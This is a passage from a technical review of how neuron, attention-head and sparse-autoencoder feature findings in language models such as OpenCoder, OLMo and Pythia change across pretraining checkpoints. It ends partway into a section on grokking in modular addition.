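Wilam's conclusion from this result, that the old carriers have lost their function, is a little too strong. For four of the 14 constructs, removing the old set did more harm than removing any of the 320 random sets, which should happen by chance for only about one construct in 321. The old carriers therefore still mattered for a few constructs. For a typical one, any remaining effect was too small to detect with so few cases.

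Over the same period, a linear probe could still tell from the activations whether the word was playing its grammatical role, even though the neurons that responded most strongly had largely changed. Wilam fitted a new probe at each of three trained checkpoints, and the median accuracy was 0.998 to 0.999 each time. Fitting a new probe is an easier test than reusing one from an early checkpoint.

### Could settled carriers have gone unnoticed?

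Before analysing the checkpoints, Wilam registered a prediction that most carrier sets would settle. Under the registered rule, a set has settled once at least 70 percent of its members remain at a later comparison checkpoint and this stays true until the end of the record. After some corrections to the rule, no construct met it.

To check whether the result of zero could reflect a failure to detect settling, Wilam altered the measured turnover series so that they settled at a known point in training, either abruptly or gradually, and applied the corrected rule to them. The rule detected more than 99 percent of the abrupt cases at every point tested from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It detected the same share of gradual cases that began by 500 billion tokens, but none that began at 1 trillion or later. It found no false cases in 338 unaltered series. The carriers of some constructs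 could therefore have started to settle gradually in the second half of training without the rule detecting it.

The corrections to the rule came after Wilam had seen the data, and two of them removed settling dates that would have supported the original prediction. Wilam describes four errors in all:

- Near the end of training, the only later checkpoints left for comparison are close by, so turnover looks low. Twelve constructs seemed to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens for this reason.
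- OpenCoder's developers also ran a short branch of training with a falling learning rate. Its checkpoints are so close together that all 169 constructs seemed to have settled at the first one.
- The size of the response to a construct seemed to grow for 144 constructs. This happened because the σ in the denominator was shrinking. The raw activations fell for 148 of the 169.
- Dividing turnover by the number of steps between checkpoints made the rate of change look constant. Turnover does not grow in proportion to the distance, and comparisons at fixed distances showed that it was slowing.

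The main conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the rule, because turnover at fixed distances stayed well above the noise in any case.

### Neurons that leave and return

Carriers that drop out of a construct's set often return. Wilam counted about 18 million cases in which a neuron was in a set at one checkpoint but not at the next. In 57 percent of them, the neuron later returned to the same set. Only 17 percent of comparable neurons that were outside the set at the same moment later entered it. The median absence was 10,000 steps.

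In 92.5 percent of departures from the top 5 percent, the neuron's score had fallen by more than the difference between its scores in the two draws of prompts. These neurons returned about as often as the rest, so small movements across the cutoff are not the main reason neurons leave and return. The sets as a whole never returned to an earlier state, and for 167 of the 169 constructs, the set most similar to any given one was always at a neighbouring checkpoint. Wilam suggests that a lasting pool of neurons can respond to a construct, with a changing selection of them in the top 5 percent at any time. Wilam did not try pooling the lists from several early checkpoints, but if this suggestion is right, the pooled list might include more of the final carriers than a list from one checkpoint, though it would also be longer.

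Part of the change is systematic, in that carriers found later respond less to a particular token and more to its grammatical role than those found early. In Python code, for example, an indented `for` and one at the start of a line are different tokens, and the model has to learn that they do the same job. The overlap between the two tokens' carrier sets rose from 44 percent of the maximum that the noise allows at the first checkpoint to 59 percent at the end. This overlap increased for all 12 constructs that have separate tokens for the two positions.

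### Why the carriers might keep changing

Wilam considers five possible causes, all of them after seeing the results.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | What the checkpoints show |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in training moves the weights in directions that do not affect the loss | Steady change at a constant learning rate, slower for common constructs | Change kept slowing, and how common a construct was made no difference |
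| Newly learned constructs displace old ones from their neurons | Faster turnover where other sets are growing | A very weak relation (correlation 0.09), and neurons in many sets turned over least |
| Neurons branch out to related constructs | A neuron that leaves one set responds more to related constructs | An apparent effect disappeared after a correction for words that the prompts had in common |
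| Many sets of neurons can do the same job, and training moves among them | The information stays readable, and neurons return | Both happened |
| Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step | Weights move even without anything to learn | The weights grew by more than 80 percent, and the developers have not published their settings |

The fourth explanation fits best, but it nearly restates the observations. It explains why the model can tolerate the change, but not what moves the weights. Wilam suggests combining it with the first explanation, so that random noise moves the weights within a region of equivalent solutions.

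The movement of the weights supports this to some extent. Under a common type of optimiser, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the steps were independent, D steps would move it by about η√D. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the movement over 20,000 to 30,000 steps was 0.65 of that distance early in training and 0.30 late. Successive steps increasingly cancelled each other out, as they would if the region were narrowing. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in recordings from the parietal and visual cortex does not fit a simple random walk either.

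In a network without nonlinear functions, many different sets of weights can produce the same output. Two linear layers compute y = W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W₁ with MW₁ and W₂ with W₂M⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but changes the activations between the layers from W₁x to MW₁x. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses networks of this kind and shows that a decoder fitted to the initial activations soon fails as the weights drift among equivalent solutions. A transformer's neurons are nonlinear, which rules out most such substitutions, so the example shows only that a network's activations can change while its function stays the same.

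Wilam cannot explain why the region would narrow while the learning rate stays constant. Training the same model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one, would help separate the causes.

### Which heads recall facts

Wilam's prompts are artificial, and Python grammar is much more regular than most of what a language model learns. Studies of factual recall in OLMo-7B found similar turnover with different methods. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, used 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada, and 40 checkpoints between 20 and 838 billion tokens. They compared these with the final model, which had trained on 2,731 billion. For each token they traced the largest contributions back from the output through the network, and then sorted the attention heads and MLP layers into four roles:

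- general components contribute to tokens throughout the sentence;
- entity components contribute to the subject and the answer;
- relation-answer components contribute to the answers for one type of fact, such as capitals;
- fact-answer components contribute to the answer for a single fact.

To qualify for a role, an attention head had to appear in more than 10 percent of the relevant circuits, and an MLP layer in more than 90 percent. A component that qualified for several roles counted only under the most general one.

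The number of active heads grew from 113 to 423 of the model's 1,024. General heads kept their role from one checkpoint to the next with a probability of 0.95. Fact-answer heads did so with a probability of only 0.48, and 29 percent of the time they dropped out of the circuits altogether. This turnover continued after the model had learned the facts. The model first answered 80 percent of questions about places correctly after 104 billion tokens, and reached the same level on questions about people's names after 293 billion.

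Hakimi and colleagues stress that the fact-answer heads in even the last checkpoint before the final model had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.2 with those in the final model. But that checkpoint is at 838 billion tokens, with almost 70 percent of training still to come. The low overlap is a good reason not to rely on a list of such heads made a third of the way through training, but it is little evidence of how much the heads change near the end. Whether a head counts as a fact-answer head can also depend on a single fact, and without a second sample of prompts it is hard to tell how much of the switching is noise.

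The MLP layers looked more stable than the heads, and most of them were general. The researchers caution that their stricter threshold may have exaggerated this, and that a layer with thousands of neurons is likely to contribute to almost everything. They lacked the computing resources to examine individual neurons.

### Which neurons recall facts

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, did examine them. They used 906 pairs of subjects and answers from 12 types of relation, including capitals, antonyms and the typical colours of fruit. For each neuron they calculated how much its output v raises the log-probability of the right answer w when added to the residual stream x:

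importance = log p(w | x + v) − log p(w | x)

They then took the most important 1 percent of OLMo-7B's MLP neurons, about 3,500, at each checkpoint. The Jaccard overlap between consecutive checkpoints in their sample peaked at 10.2 percent near step 70,000 and fell to 4.9 percent by step 600,000. Because the sets are the same size, this means about 18 percent of the neurons stayed in the set at the peak and about 9 percent at step 600,000. Random sets would have a Jaccard overlap of 0.5 percent, so the sets are clearly related, but a set from one checkpoint would still miss most of the neurons in the next. The same calculation for the individual output directions of attention heads gave a peak of 24.6 percent and a final value of 15.1 percent.

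The decline after step 70,000 may be partly due to checkpoint spacing, the first error on Wilam's list. Wang and colleagues compared checkpoints that were much closer together early in training than later, when they could be 100,000 steps apart. They also had no second sample of facts to estimate the noise. Their results, like Wilam's, show high turnover, but they do not show that it was speeding up.

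The model depended heavily on the neurons that were important at the time. With the top 1 percent removed, the right answer was among the ten most likely tokens for 96 percent fewer questions on average. Some of this drop may reflect general damage to the model, since the comparison does not include removing random neurons.

OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model from the section on induction heads, gave a different result. The overlap of the top 1 percent of neurons reached 44.2 percent by the end of training, and removing those neurons reduced performance by only 35 percent. The importance of whole layers also hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.97 between checkpoints from step 10,000 to step 600,000. Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE settles within its first 100,000 steps, less than a tenth of its training, and attribute this to its mixture-of-experts design. But the two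 models also differ in depth and training data, and the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

A later study, *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), suggests that OLMoE's neurons are less settled than its layers. Zhou and colleagues ranked all the neurons in a layer by the size of their contributions, taking into account how much weight the model gave to each neuron's MLP block, or expert. Between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE, the median rank correlation was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for whole experts. But small changes accumulated, and between the first and last pretraining checkpoints the correlation for neurons was 0.337. In a second mixture-of-experts model, OpenMoE, it was 0.450. The study also found many cases in which the ranking changed noticeably although at most 5 percent of the work had moved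 between experts, so most of the reorganisation happens inside the experts.

These findings are compatible with the high overlap late in OLMoE's training, because neighbouring checkpoints can be similar even when distant ones differ. As with semantic roles in Pythia, a finding from early in training about which layers matter is more likely to hold than one about which neurons matter.

### Universal neurons in GPT-2

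One group of neurons does appear to be stable. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. They found that 1 to 5 percent of neurons were "universal", meaning they had counterparts in other models that were active on the same inputs. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation, such as promoting or suppressing a certain group of next tokens.

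Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested whether universal neurons remain universal. They used five GPT-2 Small models after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, or 25, 50 and 75 percent of training. For each neuron in one model they looked for the best match in another:

excess correlation = highest correlation with any neuron in the other model − highest correlation after randomly mixing that model's neurons

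Neurons with an excess above 0.5 counted as universal. Their share rose from 4.7 percent at the first checkpoint to 5.7 percent at the last. More than 80 percent of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers the figure was more than 90 percent.

The two studies follow different sets of neurons, which may explain why this result seems to contradict Wilam. To count as universal, a neuron must resemble one that developed independently in another run. This criterion selects neurons whose functions training produces repeatedly, and such neurons are plausibly also more stable within a run. The persistence figure covers only about 5 percent of the model's neurons, so the rest could change completely without affecting it. Each of Wilam's sets also contains 5 percent of the neurons, but there is one set per construct, and together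 the sets included 89 percent of all neurons by the end of training.

"Persisting" also means something different in the two studies. Nandan and colleagues checked whether a neuron still had a close match in another model, not whether it still responded to the same inputs, so a neuron that changed from one common function to another would count as persistent. In Wilam's study, a neuron can leave a set while still responding to the construct if other neurons respond more. About a third of the neurons that left a set were still among the top 10 percent.

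Timing explains less of the difference. Nandan and colleagues started a quarter of the way through training, so they missed the period when carriers change fastest. But Wilam's sets kept changing well past that point.

Nandan and colleagues also found that removing the universal neurons substantially changed the models' predictions. They report that removing all the other neurons had little effect. This is surprising, since the others make up about 95 percent of the MLP neurons, and the experiment would be worth repeating.

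Both kinds of neuron may well exist in the same model. Wilam found that neurons belonging to many carrier sets turned over least, and these neurons might also appear in other runs. Testing this would require a second OpenCoder run with a different seed. If so, researchers could use agreement between two short runs to help identify the neurons in a partly trained model that are likely to last. So far, the evidence for such neurons begins only a quarter of the way through training and comes from models the size of GPT-2 Small.

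## Sparse features followed across pretraining

Turnover among neurons may overstate how much a model's representations change during pretraining. Many researchers think that a model represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons. If so, a feature could keep its direction in the residual stream while the neurons that write it are replaced by others. Several studies have therefore extracted features from a series of checkpoints and followed those instead of neurons.

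### Two ways to follow a feature

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly the feature is active on the current token, and b is a constant vector. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values of fᵢ and sets the rest to zero. Other designs add a term to the loss that penalizes active features.

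One way to follow features is to train a separate SAE on each checkpoint and match the dictionaries afterwards, by comparing either the tokens on which features are active or the features' directions. The alternative is a crosscoder, which learns a single dictionary for several checkpoints. It computes each fᵢ from all the checkpoints together but gives the feature a separate direction dᵢ(c) at each checkpoint c:

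x̂(c) = b(c) + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ(c)

loss = Σ_c ‖x(c) − x̂(c)‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ(c)‖

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the length ‖dᵢ(c)‖ is called the decoder norm. Because long directions are costly, training shrinks a feature's direction at any checkpoint where the feature does not help to reconstruct the activations. The decoder norm therefore indicates how strongly a feature is present. For two checkpoints, the usual measure is

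relative decoder norm = ‖dᵢ(2)‖ / (‖dᵢ(1)‖ + ‖dᵢ(2)‖)

A value near 0 means that the feature exists only at the first checkpoint, a value near 1 that it exists only at the second, and 0.5 that it is equally strong at both. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) points out that nothing in a standard crosscoder's training makes features fall neatly into these groups. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how networks lose earlier abilities, warns against treating the crosscoders' features as ground truth.

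The shared fᵢ removes the need to match features between checkpoints. It lets a standard crosscoder show a feature growing, fading or rotating, but not gradually coming to respond to different tokens. The crosscoder also needs activations from the final model, so it can show in retrospect which early features lasted but cannot predict from an early checkpoint which ones will last.

### Most features form after the first thousand steps

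In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer and 800 million tokens of text. They found that some features already exist in the untrained network. These weaken and recover at around step 128, then slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form at around step 1,000 and reach full strength at various points after that.

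Before step 1,000, the model mainly learns simple word statistics. Ge and colleagues found that its predictions soon came close to the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of neighbouring tokens, and that its loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from these frequencies alone. They call this a statistical phase, which is followed by a feature-learning phase. The finding supports Saphra's account of early training and suggests that a dictionary from the first few hundred steps is little help in understanding the final model.

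Feature directions also change at about step 1,000. For most features, the directions before and after that step are nearly orthogonal, so knowing one barely helps to predict the other. The directions then rotate more slowly, and at the end of pretraining they still resemble those from just after step 1,000. A direction found at step 5,000 is therefore much more likely to be useful in the final model than one found at step 500.

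Most features that form during training also last. Ge and colleagues found that most features had a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60 percent of checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints date from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that formed at step 1,000 had to last almost to the end to pass 60 percent. To check that the decoder norm shows whether a feature is present, Ge and colleagues trained probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations when the feature was active. The probes made smaller errors where the norm was higher, and the correlation between error and norm averaged −0.87.

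More complex features tend to appear later in pretraining. Ge and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites varied contexts). The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when a feature peaked. Timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in complexity, so an early checkpoint can contain complex features and a late one can gain simple ones. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

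The second range is surprisingly late, since induction heads form within the first few thousand steps. One possible reason is a fault that Ge and colleagues found in their method, which is that the crosscoder can split a lasting feature whose activity changes slightly into several short-lived ones. In Pythia-160M, three crosscoder features all responded to long stretches of repeated text, but each existed for only part of training, and one took over where another stopped. Nearly every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature. Larger dictionaries used more features for this concept. Anyone who looked only at the last of these features would have dated the concept far too late. Ge and colleagues describe such splitting as rare and found it mostly among features that are active very often.

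Among the features that affect subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", those for plural nouns came first in Pythia-160M, and those that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" came later. Three features that respond to such phrases each had the largest effect at different times in pretraining. The heads in Pythia 1B's agreement circuit replaced one another in a similar way.

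### When a feature matters for a task

A feature can be present at a checkpoint without affecting the model's answers. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) measured this effect directly. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and the multilingual model BLOOM 1B. For each feature, they estimated how much its removal would favour the wrong verb form:

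m = log p(wrong form) − log p(right form)

effect = m without the feature − m with the feature

They then divided the effect at each checkpoint by the total across checkpoints, ignoring signs:

relative indirect effect at c = |effect at c| / Σ |effect at each checkpoint|

The table gives this measure for four features of Pythia 1B.

| What the feature responds to | Step 512 | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
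|---|---|---|---|
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Accuracy on agreement had levelled off by step 2,000. Most features with large effects mattered both at step 2,000 and at the end of training, but many mattered at only one of those points. Early in training, the important features tended to respond to particular words or word endings, while later ones tended to respond to broader grammatical classes. The late preposition feature is consistent with Yao and colleagues' finding of a second route through the preposition in the same model.

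As BLOOM trained, features specific to one language gave way to features shared by several. Bayazit and colleagues compared the ten most important features for number agreement in each language. The overlap between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell slightly between 6 and 55 billion tokens, then rose well above its earlier level by 341 billion. Accuracy was already close to its final level at 55 billion tokens, but a study of that checkpoint would have underestimated how similarly the finished model treats these languages.

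The relative indirect effect ignores signs, so a feature that harms the answer early in training and helps equally later would score 0.5 at both checkpoints and look stable. Dahiya and Blondin found such reversals in the heads that copy names, so features could reverse too. The measure also gives the effects' proportions rather than their sizes, though Bayazit and colleagues limited this problem by selecting features with large effects. They estimated the effects from gradients, which they acknowledge does not guarantee a causal relationship, and they labelled the features by hand.

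### Fifty long-lived features

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used separate SAEs instead of a crosscoder. They trained one SAE for each of four layers at each of seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000. They matched features between successive checkpoints by the correlation of their activations on the same 20,000 tokens, which had to be at least 0.5. They then selected the features that were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after step 0, which they call carriers. This report calls them long-lived features to avoid confusion with Wilam's carriers.

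| | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived features | 51 | 49 |
| Already present at step 1,000 | 37 (73%) | 29 (59%) |
| Extra loss when all are removed | 0.90 nats | 0.52 nats |
| Extra loss when they get back their directions from step 1,000 | 0.96 nats | 0.61 nats |
| Extra loss when a similar number of equally broad but shorter-lived features are removed | 0.57 nats | 0.14 nats |

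The selection rule favours early features, which inflates the percentages in the second row. The six checkpoints are steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, and a feature that first appears after step 40,000 can't qualify. Stecher and colleagues point out that the share of features that existed by step 1,000 rises to 100 percent under a stricter rule, which requires features to be present at all six checkpoints, but this is true by definition because step 1,000 is one of the six.

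Someone who has only the early checkpoint would find it more useful to know how many of its features will last. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active features at step 1,000 in the four layers, and 37 of them, or 1.2 percent, met the researchers' definition of long-lived. More than that probably survived. Of the quarter of features whose activity varied most at step 1,000, 43 percent, or more than 300 features, lasted to the end, compared with 0.6 percent of the quarter whose activity varied least. The 51 long-lived features must therefore have met some further condition, probably that their activity covers that of many narrower features.

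Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict which features would be long-lived from their activity at step 1,000. Given one feature that would be long-lived and one that would not, their classifier ranked the long-lived one higher about 80 percent of the time. This is well above chance, but long-lived features are so rare that most of the classifier's top choices were wrong. In Pythia-160M, which had 37 long-lived features, only four of the classifier's top 37 choices were long-lived.

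### The same meaning in a different direction

At step 1,000, the long-lived features are already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions are still close to random compared with the final ones. When Stecher and colleagues put the early directions into the final dictionary and left the rest unchanged, the loss rose slightly more than when they removed the features altogether. An early description of what a feature responds to may therefore hold for the final model even though the early direction is useless there, and someone who wants to monitor or amplify the feature in that model would have to find its direction again.

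Some of this degradation may not be due to the features themselves. A rotation of the whole activation space would make every early direction wrong in the final model, even if the features kept their positions relative to one another, and Stecher and colleagues did not correct for this. About a quarter of the long-lived features in Pythia-160M did not exist at step 1,000, so they had no early direction of their own to restore. Step 1,000 is also an unlucky choice, because Ge and colleagues found that directions turn sharply around then. Directions from a few thousand steps later might work much better, but Stecher and colleagues have no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 10,000.

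It is also unclear how much we can infer from the long-lived features about what the model has learned. In Pythia-160M, 32 of the 51 had a reasonably clear interpretation, such as words that introduce a new point in an argument. These are the features a researcher would most want to carry over from an early checkpoint, but removing all 32 together raised the loss by 0.001 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. Removing the other 19, many of which respond to broken characters and fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, raised it by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval from 0.06 to 2.55.

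The SAEs were trained on only about 256,000 activations (4,000 steps of 64 each, though an appendix gives a total of 128,000), or roughly five for each of the 49,152 features in a Pythia-160M dictionary. By comparison, Bayazit and colleagues trained on 400 million tokens. Stecher and colleagues report that the pattern held with more SAE training, and that the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12 percent between seeds. They counted a feature as active only if it responded to at least 0.5 percent of tokens, so the study does not cover rare features, including those for many specific concepts.

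The SAE method failed in the last layer of Pythia-160M. The number of active features there fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, and none of the 51 long-lived features is in this layer. By the end, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Ten times as much SAE training left 38 active features instead of 37, so the small training budget was not the cause. The activations had changed, varying along about 13 dimensions instead of 84, and their largest values had fallen to a seventh of their earlier size. The model's loss kept improving, so the sudden drop in features probably reflects a limit on what an SAE can separate more than a loss of features in the model. Someone who studied the model only up to step 80,000, more than halfway through pretraining, would not have anticipated this change.

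### The output matrix also develops

A model can only express what it has represented if its last step can read it. This step multiplies the final hidden state h, the residual stream after the last layer, by the unembedding matrix, which has one row w for each token in the vocabulary:

logit of a token = h · w

Training changes both the hidden state and the matrix that reads it, so a better answer can come from an improvement in either. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated the two by fitting a crosscoder to the rows of the matrix at 32 checkpoints, without using activations.

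In Pythia-160M, 1B and 6.9B, the matrix reorganised between about steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4 to 1.1 percent of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came 1 to 3 percent of the way through the main pretraining stage, but it did not stand out clearly from random variation (p = 0.12). The Pythia period includes the end of the learning-rate warmup, at step 1,430, and the point at which Ge and colleagues saw features form and directions turn.

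Nearly all features of the matrix in Pythia-6.9B persisted through training, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. Features found soon after an early reorganisation may therefore not be the final ones. But the comparison depends partly on the method, because the share of features in each group changed with the dictionary's size and sparsity. The choice of checkpoints matters even more. In Pythia 1B, 24 percent of features appeared early and then decayed when the crosscoder included the earliest checkpoints, but only 0.02 percent did when it started at step 256.

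He and colleagues also found that an early model can represent an answer that it does not give. At step 1,000, Pythia 1B continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" rather than "are". If the same hidden state passes through the final model's output matrix instead, "are" scores higher than "is". Over a larger set of such sentences, using the final matrix raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 percent. The gain disappeared when the researchers rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, so better organisation of the final matrix does not by itself explain the gain. In Pythia-6.9B at step 512, a probe could read the subject's number from the hidden state almost perfectly, while the model's own answers were at chance.

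This affects some of the earlier evidence about attention heads. Tigges and colleagues identified name movers by passing a head's output through the unembedding matrix of the same checkpoint. This test would miss a head that already copied names in a form the matrix could not yet decode, so some heads may have formed earlier than they seemed to. The problem should be small after the first few percent of training, because each checkpoint's hidden states then work best with its own matrix or that of a neighbouring checkpoint.

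The timing also depends on how a model is trained. He et al. trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the learning rate of the output matrix. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the number of steps the matrix's typical feature took to peak. At 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest model's loss was 2.08 nats lower than the slowest model's, but after 10 billion tokens all the models were within 0.06 nats of one another. Someone comparing short runs could therefore mistake a model whose output matrix learns faster for a better model.

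### SAEs also find features in untrained models

All of these studies assume that a dictionary describes what a model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model explained each feature, then judged from the explanation alone whether highlighted tokens activated that feature. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Common measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations did not reliably distinguish them either.

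A random network can produce interpretable features because its input already has structure. If each token's vector is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a random matrix gives another sum of the same number of directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can recover these directions, but they mostly stand for single tokens. Heap and colleagues found that features in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens in trained models than in random ones, where they respond to only one or a few. They conclude that high scores are not enough to show that an SAE has found something the model learned, not that SAEs fail on trained models.

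Studies of checkpoints risk finding false stability. A feature that responds to the token "the" can appear at step 0 and at the end of training with the same description and nearly the same activity, even if the model has learned nothing about that word. Stecher and colleagues match features by their activity on a fixed text, so such features match easily. Over a third of their long-lived features in Pythia-160M were weakly active before training began. A useful control would match the final model's features with those of a network with random weights and set aside any that match equally well.

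### Dictionaries vary between seeds

Two SAEs trained on the same model can also learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. So if separate SAEs trained on two checkpoints share only 30 percent of their features, the model might not have changed at all between them. TopK SAEs, the kind Stecher and colleagues used, varied more across seeds than SAEs with a penalty on the size of fᵢ.

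The features that recur across seeds also seem to be the more important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that these features contribute most to reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The others have little effect individually, but together they tend to span the same few dimensions in each run, divided into different features. Comparing these subspaces across checkpoints, or keeping only features that recur between seeds, would avoid much of the false change. Training a second SAE on the same checkpoint would show how much remains, as Wilam's second draw of prompts did for neurons.

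### Very large activations distort the ranking

The features with the largest effects, however, can be less likely than random ones to reappear in a second run. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured a feature's importance by how much the loss rose when they removed it. In five models, including Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, between 43 and 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in a second run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random ones.

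The cause is a handful of extremely large activations, which accompany attention sinks. In the middle layers of the models studied, these activations put 70 to 99.9 percent of all variation along a single direction. One feature could represent this direction, but so can a group of features that each point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. TopK SAE training doesn't favor either solution, so each seed produces a different group. Removing one feature from the group upsets the cancellation and does a lot of damage, which puts the group at the top of the ranking.

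The dominant direction also makes reconstructions look better than they are. If it accounts for a share w of the variation and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ unexplained share overall / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) explained 99.96 percent of the variation but only 67 percent of the variation outside the dominant direction. SAEs fitted to an early and a late checkpoint could therefore explain almost all of the variation in each and still miss a large change between them.

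Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred across seeds from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. The correction also worked for crosscoders, raising the share from 2.7 to 93 percent for one trained on step 71,000 and the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B. Without the correction, retraining that crosscoder with another seed would change almost the entire list of features that matter most at both checkpoints.

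This may also help explain why restoring early directions harms Pythia-160M. Stecher and colleagues used TopK SAEs in the model's middle layers and did not remove the dominant direction. If some of their long-lived features belong to such a group of cancelling features, rotating them would upset the cancellation and harm the model, whether or not it relies on what those features respond to. Comparing each feature with the dominant direction would show whether any belong to such a group.

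Even the relative decoder norm depends on how a crosscoder is set up. For the same pair of checkpoints, Delisle and Tan varied only the strength of the penalty in the crosscoder formula above. They counted a feature as exclusive to one checkpoint if its relative norm was below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| λ | Active features per token | Only at step 71,000 | Only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,433 | 13.43% | 0.64% |
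| 0.003 | 756 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 73 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

About one feature in seven seems to disappear in the second half of pretraining when the crosscoder is trained with a weak penalty, but hardly any do with a stronger one. None disappeared with a TopK crosscoder or with a penalty on the combined length of a feature's two directions, which gives training little reason to shrink one of them to zero. As a control, the researchers gave the crosscoder the same checkpoint twice, and no setting produced features exclusive to one copy. The disappearances under the weak penalty therefore probably reflect some real difference between the checkpoints, but their number depends mostly on the setting.

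## Small networks trained far past their first solution

Pretraining usually ends while a language model is still improving, so it is hard to tell which of the model's mechanisms further training would have replaced. Small networks trained on artificial tasks need so little compute that researchers can keep training them long after they have solved the task, and their mechanisms are sometimes simple enough to describe exactly. These networks provide the clearest cases of an early analysis that was correct when it was made but does not hold for the final model. "Final" here means at the end of the training run, since these experiments have no fine-tuning stage.

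### Memorising before adding

The best-known case is grokking, or late generalisation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 steps, each using the whole training set. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about step 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100 percent.

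The final network treats numbers as angles. For a frequency k, it represents a as cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa), where wₖ = 2πk/113, and does the same for b. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using the identity

cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa) cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa) sin(wₖb)

and the matching one for the sine. Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c the score

logit(c) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(wₖ(a + b − c))

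where αₖ is the weight of frequency k. For the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1. The network needs several frequencies because one alone barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. It used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. With all five at equal weight, it would score 1.4 against 5.

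This formula accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the network's logits. Removing the five frequencies from the logits reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 percent.

### A mechanism that forms out of sight

Nanda and colleagues used their description of the final network to look back at earlier checkpoints. They defined two progress measures, which track how far a mechanism has developed:

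- restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies and a constant remain in the logits, so it falls as the Fourier solution (the one based on these frequencies) improves;
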